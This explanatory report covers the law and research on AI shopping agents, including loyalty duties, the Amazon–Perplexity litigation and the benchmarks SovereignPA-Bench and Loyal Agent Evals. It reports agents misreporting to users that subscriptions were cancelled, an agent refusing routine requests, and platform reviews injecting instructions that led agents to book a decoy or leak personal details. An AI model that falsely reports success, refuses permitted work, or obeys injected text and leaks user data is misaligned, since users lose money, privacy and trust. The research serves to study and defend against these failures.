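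The user may have to honour what the software agrees to. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract on someone's behalf even if no person reviewed it. European law is less settled. CERRE's *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, a policy paper from a Brussels think tank, calls on lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid.

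Overspending raises a similar problem. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who spends $150 on a courier despite a $100 limit may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the loss falls on the user, the operator or the seller, depending on their contracts.

Businesses are responsible for what their own software tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger won because the information was false, so the ruling does not settle whether an airline would be liable if its chatbot truthfully recommended its most profitable flight.

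### The rules on deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decision. A flight assistant that calls itself independent and hides its commission would probably be deceptive under this test, while one that introduces itself as an airline's sales assistant probably would not. It is harder to judge a general chatbot that doesn't disclose whom it works for. Users can't sue under the federal ban themselves, though many state laws let them bring similar claims.

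Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users, clearly and in real time, which items are ads, whose ads they are, who paid for them if that was someone else, and the main criteria for showing them to that user. Few of the ads that researchers found in MCP tools came with that much information. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A marketplace fits this definition well, but a chatbot that writes a private answer fits it less well, and a tool that only supplies data to the chatbot may not fit at all. A separate EU rule requires traders that show search results to disclose which ones are ads or rank higher because someone paid.

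In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty new obligations. The Act would cover services including online shops and booking sites, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

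It is unclear whether the proposal would do much about shopping agents. In 2025, the law professor Christoph Busch argued that the Act would be outdated from the start if it assumed that a human always makes the purchase (Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). On the day the Commission published its text, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) still listed protection in relation to AI agents among the questions that need careful study.

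The UK has published the most direct guidance. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In one example, the CMA says that a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and then finds the cheapest matching deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

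Comparing an AI agent to an employee makes it easy to decide who is liable, but an employee works for the business, not the customer. The CMA's companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), goes a little further. It lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" and concludes that steering is likely to be unlawful if it harms consumers' economic interests. On that reading, UK law might prohibit some disloyal recommendations without creating a general duty of loyalty.

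### Labels that only the agent reads

When a shopping agent leaves a marketplace's "Sponsored" label out of its answer, the user may buy a promoted product without knowing it was promoted. It is hard to say who broke the law. The marketplace properly labeled the product on its page, and the agent's operator may not count as an advertiser because it received nothing from the seller.

If an agent drops an ad label, a court could decide that the marketplace did not do enough to let the user identify the ad, or that the user could have opened the page and looked. General bans on misleading omissions cover some of these cases. The CMA warns businesses not to let their agents mislead customers by omission, so an operator that designed its agent to drop labels would be taking a legal risk in the UK. An operator whose agent dropped them by accident might escape blame until someone pointed out the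 problem.

These bans still depend on how a piece of information would affect a consumer's decision. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that advertising law, disclosure rules and even trademarks are all based on the assumption that a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction. If an agent chooses and pays by itself, no person is deliberating. A label might still influence the agent, since some models are slightly less likely to buy a product marked "Sponsored", but the law does not require an agent to consider it.

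CERRE suggests "compliance by protocol", which means building information duties, consent and redress into the technical standards that agents use to trade. The proposed data fields for sponsored results in MCP would be one example. A law requiring these fields to be filled in would also need to require the operator to show them to the user, or to apply the user's instructions about sponsored products before paying.

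### Google Shopping

The EU's longest dispute over a biased intermediary began in 2010, when the European Commission started investigating Google's search results. The Commission found that Google placed its own price-comparison service in a prominent box near the top of the page, while its algorithms demoted rival services. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four. The top result on the first page typically received about 35% of clicks, compared with about 1% for the first result on page two.

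In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. Google appealed twice, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began. The court held that a dominant company may sometimes favour its own services over its rivals', but that Google had done so unlawfully in the particular circumstances of this case.

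The case protected competition between services, which benefited shoppers only indirectly. Google had no duty to find each user the best price. Rivals brought the compensation claims, and in November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay one of them, Idealo, about €465 million. A small shopping agent that favoured its own products could fall outside this body of law, even if it treated its users badly, because it does not dominate a market.

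The newer Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing by designated large platforms without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse of dominance. In March 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Google Search was breaking this rule as well. The faster procedure would help with AI agents, since several generations of models could be released and replaced during a 14-year case.

### The FTC against Amazon

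The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Most of the complaint concerns sellers. It alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and in effect makes sellers buy its delivery services. But it also alleges that Amazon fills its search results with irrelevant ads and favours its own products over products it knows are better.

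The FTC's complaint alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more ads that the company classed as "defects", meaning irrelevant to the search, because the ads earned Amazon more than it lost in sales from the worse results. This is the trade-off in Hagiu and Jullien's model of search diversion, in which an intermediary loses some customers but earns more from the rest. If the FTC proves this allegation, it will have internal evidence of a motive that outside auditors can only infer.

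Amazon denies breaking the law. In 2024, the judge let the federal claims go ahead and dismissed some of the states' claims. That decision means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it happened. The trial, originally set for October 2026, is now due to begin in February 2027.

In a separate case, the FTC accused Amazon of tricking people into Prime subscriptions and making it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in customer refunds. The ban on deception therefore covers a screen's design as well as its words. But the Prime case concerned people who had not meant to subscribe, whereas shoppers who see biased search results usually do mean to buy what they choose. The monopoly case rests on the idea that competition should keep Amazon's results unbiased, and does not depend on Amazon being the shopper's agent.

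### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon demanded in October 2025 that Perplexity stop this, and sued a few days later. Both companies claimed to be defending customers. Payments Dive reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, putting customers' data at risk and not letting users shop for the best prices. Perplexity called the demand bullying and a threat to user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

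The main legal question was whether a shopping agent needs the shop's permission, as well as the customer's, to enter the customer's account. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the judge saw strong evidence that Comet had entered the accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. On this view, customers could not authorise an agent to enter their accounts if the shop objected.

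The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August 2026. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and that the user, rather than the assistant, accesses Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using such agents.

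The decision relied on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran entirely on its operator's servers, even if the user gave it the same request.

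The court also stressed that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In an amended complaint filed eleven days later, Amazon relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its shop, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

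Under hacking law, Comet's assistant is the user's tool, so the user counts as the one accessing the shop. This doesn't settle whose interests the assistant serves while shopping, because a tool can carry out a user's request and still favour its maker's partners. The court had no reason to examine Perplexity's recommendations.

The dispute also affects which agents people can choose. If Amazon can use its terms of service to block outside agents, its customers may be left with Amazon's own assistant, which has the conflict of interest that a "bring-your-own" agent might avoid. Amazon has reasonable concerns about security and about agents that don't identify themselves. Its complaint that agents bypass its personalised pages is less convincing as a defence of customers' interests, because those pages also carry its ads and promote its own brands.

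In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that, under the ruling, Amazon might bring claims against users if they are the ones who access the site. Few people check a shop's terms before sending an agent there.

### Should operators owe a duty of loyalty?

Lindsay Owens and Nia Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, want AI agents to have the same duties as human agents. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (2026), they argue an agent booking a holiday should have to find the cheapest flight that meets the user's criteria, not the one that earns its operator the most. They cite Walmart's statement that shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more than those who don't. This is weak evidence that Sparky steers shoppers, because people already planning a large order may be more likely to use an assistant.

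One objection is that loyalty is too vague to program or enforce. Owens and Law reply that if companies can't ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them. But even a faithful agent will sometimes misjudge what its user wants, and a rule that punished every poor choice would keep useful products off the market. When a human agent's instructions are vague, courts applying agency law ask what the agent could reasonably have understood, and they could apply the same test to an operator's design.

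The ban on secret profits is also much clearer than a duty to find the best product, because an operator knows whether a seller paid it. A regulator could require the operator to disclose such payments and to test whether they change its recommendations, without having to decide which product is best for each buyer.

Cost is a more serious objection. When the UK banned commissions for investment advisers at the end of 2012, customers had to pay for advice directly. An official review in 2016 found that good advice was affordable mainly for wealthier people. The effect on shopping agents should be smaller because software is much cheaper to provide than an hour with an adviser. Still, some free services would probably shrink or start to charge.

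Users can save money by paying for loyal advice. In the Lisbon example, a traveller who paid a $60 fee for it and took the $520 flight would spend $580, compared with $640 after free advice from an agent that favoured the airline. For a $10 mousepad, however, even a small fee could cost the user more than biased advice would. Agency law lets a client consent to a conflict of interest, so an operator could offer a free version funded by sellers, but the consent would mean little if it were buried in the terms of service.

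A sensible duty would depend on what the operator offers. Requiring Walmart's assistant to send customers to a cheaper rival would be strange, since customers can see that it belongs to Walmart. The case for such a requirement is much stronger when an operator presents an agent as the user's own and lets it spend the user's money.

### Standard labels and portable profiles

Bartholomew and Becher propose lighter measures. Companies would publish "algorithmic nutrition labels" stating which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations, and outside auditors would check them. The first two disclosures are practical, but the third is harder because a language model has no fixed formula to publish, and a company could truthfully list "price, quality and relevance" without revealing much. Audits would also cost small operators proportionately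 more. Labels also have a limited effect, since a "Sponsored" label and a warning left most of the chatbot's influence intact in the book experiment.

They also want users to be able to move their preferences, histories and agent profiles to a competing service. The CMA likewise warns that people who can't take their data and their agent's "memory" with them may become locked in. Portability would make users' threat to leave more credible, and in the economic models that threat is one of the main restraints on a biased adviser. But it would not help users who never notice the bias, and a detailed profile could be valuable to a thief or to a seller that wants to know how much someone will pay.

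A portable profile could also carry an outdated picture of the user to a new agent. Bartholomew and Becher worry that an agent trained on old purchases will freeze people's tastes, and a new agent that imported the same history would start with the same problem. Users would need to be able to edit the profile as well as move it. Bartholomew and Becher also propose an "off button" that would let people choose for themselves when a buying decision has personal or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott.

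Because the technology changes quickly, they would also make any new rules expire unless lawmakers renewed them. This would remove outdated rules, but it would also give companies a reason to delay costly changes and lobby against renewal.

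## Designs for agents that answer to the user

Users may not have to wait for the law to make platforms loyal if they can bring their own agent. Van Loo (2026), in *Consumer Agents*, describes two tools that have long been technically possible: a browser plug-in that filters toxic posts out of a feed, and an assistant that finds and buys the best deal so the user doesn't have to visit every shop. But Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, observe that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft want to build the leading agents themselves or steer those that others build. Researchers have started to test designs for agents that serve the user, so far mostly on simulated platforms.

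### Re-ranking what the platform offers

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *iAgent*, leave the platform's recommender alone and reorder its list before the user sees it. Their agent works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's instruction, writes down what it knows about such products and decides whether to look up more.
2. The model reorders the list using this knowledge, the item descriptions and the user's history.
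3. A check compares the new list with the old one. If the model has dropped or invented an item, it has to try again.

A fuller version, i²Agent, also keeps a written profile of its one user, which excludes other people's behaviour. To build the profile, the model predicts which of two items the user chose, receives the actual choice and any review, and then revises the profile. When the user gives a new instruction, the model selects the relevant parts of the profile and history.

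Xu and colleagues tested both versions on data from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp. Each list held one item the user had chosen and nine random ones. A language model wrote the instructions from users' reviews of the chosen items, and the researchers discarded instructions that made the chosen item too obvious. i²Agent put the chosen item first in 31% to 46% of lists, depending on the dataset. The best rival method did so in 22% to 35%, and a random order would do so in 10%. A real platform's list would be harder to sort, because most of its items would be plausible.

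The claim that the agent shields users from ads has weaker support. The researchers inserted an ad from another category, such as a film among books, and i²Agent kept it out of first place 77% of the time on Amazon books and 88% on Yelp, more often than the other methods did. But if each list of ten gained one ad, as the published formula implies, a random order would keep the ad out of first place 91% of the time. A film among books is also much easier to spot than a sponsored book.

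A re-ranker can't restore an item that the platform left out. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) may offer a way around this by using an agent's own investigations and knowledge to build a personal recommender without additional data. i²Agent's profile is also based on past choices, so it may reflect what the user chooses on impulse. The user can at least overrule the profile through the instruction.

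### Bookings, personal details and consent

An agent that books and buys can do more damage than one that sorts a list. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tests agents on 1,920 simulated bookings, from flights to phone plans. (The current version replaces all of an earlier version's results.) The agent has the user's request, standing rules, a dated memory of preferences and twelve personal details, including a Social Security number and a health condition. Its rule is to choose the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements. The platform offers six options, including a decoy that meets the requirements but costs 10% to 25% more.

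An agent succeeds only if it places the right order, shares only the details the service needs, asks before sharing details the user wants to control, stays within its spending authority and reports truthfully. Among 17 open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B had the highest success rate, at 82%, followed by gpt-oss-120B at 53%. The lowest rate was 2%. A simple program with fixed rules scored 100%, so the tasks are solvable, but it had a vocabulary, which no real website supplies, linking users' phrases to product features. The models ran with little or no reasoning before each action, which may have lowered their scores.

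When the user added a requirement partway through, agents booked the new correct option 54% of the time. Overall success was 10 points higher than without the change, but only because the new requirement ruled out the decoy and left one option that met every requirement. Agents did worse when the user's memory entry said the preference was undecided and told them to ask, which they did in only 46% of episodes.

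The table shows what the platform's tactics did, averaged over the models.

| Tactic | What the agent did | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label and top position for the decoy | Booked the decoy | 11% | 12% |
| Scarcity banner and countdown on the decoy | Booked the decoy | 11% | 14% |
| Review telling AI assistants to book the decoy | Booked the decoy | 12% | 33% |
| Extra selected in advance | Bought an unwanted extra | 0% | 11% |
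| Two unnecessary "recommended" fields on the form | Sent an unneeded detail | 2.4% | 58% |
| Review telling AI assistants to reveal personal details | Sent at least one of them | 0.7% | 41% |

Sponsorship mattered far less in Liu's study than in the flight-booking tests. In those tests, the operator asked for bias toward sponsored flights, and most of that bias disappeared once the customer asked for the cheapest acceptable flight. Users in Liu's study always give a rule of that kind.

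Even without any of these tactics, in 22% of episodes agents sent a detail without consulting the user, who had asked to be consulted. The service nearly always needed the detail, and the simulated user would have agreed to share it, but a real user might have preferred to book elsewhere. An agent could avoid this by asking before every step, but then the user has delegated very little. A program that did so succeeded every time but asked roughly two unnecessary questions per booking. The more faithful models asked fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models kept repeating theirs.

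Liu also had agents try to cancel subscriptions while the platform offered a discount or a pause. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, four of the models accepted offers 168 times in another 1,343 attempts. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that it had cancelled, so a user who believed the agent would keep paying. One tiny model made 108 of these false reports.

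Two defences helped a little. Listing the scoring criteria in the prompt raised success by 9 points for one model and 5 for another. Hiding promotional labels, reviews and optional form fields from the agent raised it by 5 and 4 points respectively. Neither defence stopped the agents from regularly skipping consultations.

### When an agent may buy without asking

An agent may find the right product and still lack permission to buy it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) describes a ladder of actions: recommend, shortlist, add to the cart, go to checkout, purchase. The agent can also search further, ask a question or stop. How far up the ladder it may go depends on the user's taste, on "warrant" (whether the product information settles the user's known concern), on whether the user can return the item, on the price relative to the user's limit, and on any real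 time pressure.

The researchers used real shoppers' review histories to write cases in which every factor favoured buying, then changed one factor at a time. They tested sixteen models on these cases under five standing instructions, which ranged from buying only when certain to "just buy the best match".

Under the most cautious instruction, every model held back when evidence was missing or contradictory. Under the most permissive, they held back only 60% of the time on average. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 nearly always held back, and GPT-5 mini almost never did. In 60% of the cases where a model went ahead on weak evidence, it had correctly recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

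Explicit limits worked much better. Models almost never bought at 20% above the user's stated ceiling, although below it the price hardly affected them unless the instruction was cautious. This suits an existing Amazon feature, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Survey show most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026), that lets its assistant buy an item automatically when the price falls to a level the customer sets. However, a price trigger doesn't check other requirements, such as whether shoes will fit.

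Shimizu and colleagues built a controller called C3-P to catch that kind of gap. Before an order goes through, a second, cheaper model reads only the product information and the user's concern. If the information doesn't settle the concern, the controller replaces the order with a request to confirm.

Suppose a shopper has often complained that shoes pinch her toes. She has set a limit of $100 and told her agent to just buy the best match. The agent finds a wide-toe sneaker, reduced to $60, in a style she likes. Some reviewers call it roomy and others say it pinches. A permissive agent would buy it. C3-P compares the reviews with her complaint, finds that they conflict, and holds the order to ask her about the width. If the reviewers had agreed that the shoe was wide, C3-P would have placed the order without asking. It doesn't check whether a sale is final or whether an unrated seller is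 offering a huge unexplained discount, so neither would have stopped the order.

When the researchers applied C3-P to the models' recorded decisions, it stopped every purchase that rested on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it asked 181 questions, while always confirming would have required 657. But the researchers created the gaps in the evidence themselves, using short product descriptions, and they have not tested the controller on a live shop.

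People also disagree about what an agent may do. Fifteen people judged the cases as if they were the shopper. Even when everything favoured buying, they refused an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments, and mostly wanted the agent to confirm first. A statistical model trained mainly on one person's judgments predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with 86% accuracy for fashion and 81% for hotels. Always predicting a refusal would be right about 75% of the time for fashion and 50% for hotels, so the model improves on it by about 11 and 31 percentage points. Learning when a person would allow an automatic purchase takes a few dozen of their judgments. Only one person had enough data to test whether this carries over between products, and their fashion judgments were a poor guide to their hotel judgments.

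### The Loyal Agents project

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab want shoppers to be able to recognise loyal AI agents. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes the April 2025 workshop that led to their joint project. The lab's *Loyal Agents* lists the project's plans, which include a neutral service that rates agents, a way for users to delegate authority and revoke it, and a Human Context Protocol to connect chatbots with separate managers of a user's memories.

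The partners have not settled what loyalty requires. Participants at one workshop debated whether an agent must actively advance its user's interests or only avoid doing harm, according to Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*. Some wanted three grades of loyalty, and others wanted a single pass-fail standard.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a first test, which Stanford's side of the project commissioned. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, a contract setting out its duties and a file of spending limits, approved shops and preferences. A grading model then passed 33 of its 40 replies to consumer requests and all 7 of its replies to business requests. The seven replies that failed were all refusals. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, for example, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions. It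 also failed for refusing to produce a third person's credit report, though many people would consider that the right answer.

The test provides more evidence about overcaution than about loyalty, since only 3 of the 47 scenarios contained a conflict of interest that the software could score. The model passed all three, but in one of them, a request for a television, it did not explicitly disclose the affiliate payments it was supposed to mention. Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method and does not certify any agent as loyal.

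### Who would pay

A company that offers a loyal agent gives up commissions, so it needs another source of income. Greenwood proposes a paid tier with duties of loyalty written into the contract. Software companies that serve law firms often accept such duties, because a firm might lose legal privilege over client files if it gave them to a supplier without those duties. An agent company could sell similar promises to consumers. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included a duty of loyalty. Paying for a higher tier generally didn't change that.

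For a regular shopper, such a tier could cost less than biased advice, as the fee did in the Lisbon example. But unlike a law firm, which knows what it stands to lose, the shopper never sees the loss and so compares the fee with a free service. A paid tier therefore needs independent tests that show shoppers the loss, such as the ratings the project plans. The tester would need funding from outside the companies it grades.

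Non-profits could also run agents. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that loyalty might set such agents apart from commercial ones. Anyone can download the most faithful model in Liu's tests, so a user with the skill and a powerful enough computer could run it without an operator.

### Whether platforms can block or mislead it

Some platforms block shopping agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported in October that retailers were divided over how much access to give agents, and that Amazon was blocking outside ones. The appeal ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity did not rule out such bans in a shop's terms of service.

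Competition should lead many shops to let agents in, because a shop that agents cannot read drops out of their comparisons. Shops so large that customers start their search there face much less of this pressure, and for them a legal right of access would be more dependable. Van Loo traces the lack of such a right in the United States to the 1930s, when lawmakers strengthened the help that workers got from unions and investors got from stockbrokers, but did not do the same for consumers. A workable right would still have to let shops turn away agents that put customers' accounts at risk.

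Once an agent has access to a platform, the platform can try to mislead it. Extra instructions helped only modestly in Liu's tests, so a better defence is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that doesn't have the user's Social Security number cannot type it into a form. Ordinary software could withhold the details a booking needs until the user approves, much as C3-P withholds an order. Liu did not test this safeguard, and it would not help if the platform hid the best offer. The agent could discover that only by looking elsewhere.

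### Interests the user never stated

Liu acknowledges that every breach counted violates an instruction the agent had, so a perfect score would not show that an agent protects interests its user forgot to mention. Some results suggest that agents can fail to protect such interests. Four models treated "please cancel" as compatible with a discount or a pause unless the user had ruled these out. In Shimizu and colleagues' tests, the neutral shopping request named only a size, and models went ahead 89% of the time with clothes that the case described as a poor match for the shopper's taste.

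So obedience is not enough, but an agent that acted on its own idea of what is good for the user could be worse. It might refuse reasonable requests, as GPT-4o mini did, or override a considered choice. When an agent infers that the user may have an interest they haven't stated, it can mention it and let the user decide. If someone who recently bought a back brace asks for a cheap office chair, the agent can point out that the cheapest one has no lumbar support, then order the chair the user picks and remember that choice.

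This works only if something in the record prompts the agent to ask and it asks at a good moment. An agent told to keep the kitchen stocked with crisps will follow that instruction for years with nothing in the record to prompt a question. It would learn more by asking about the standing order once a month than by asking when the last bag runs out.
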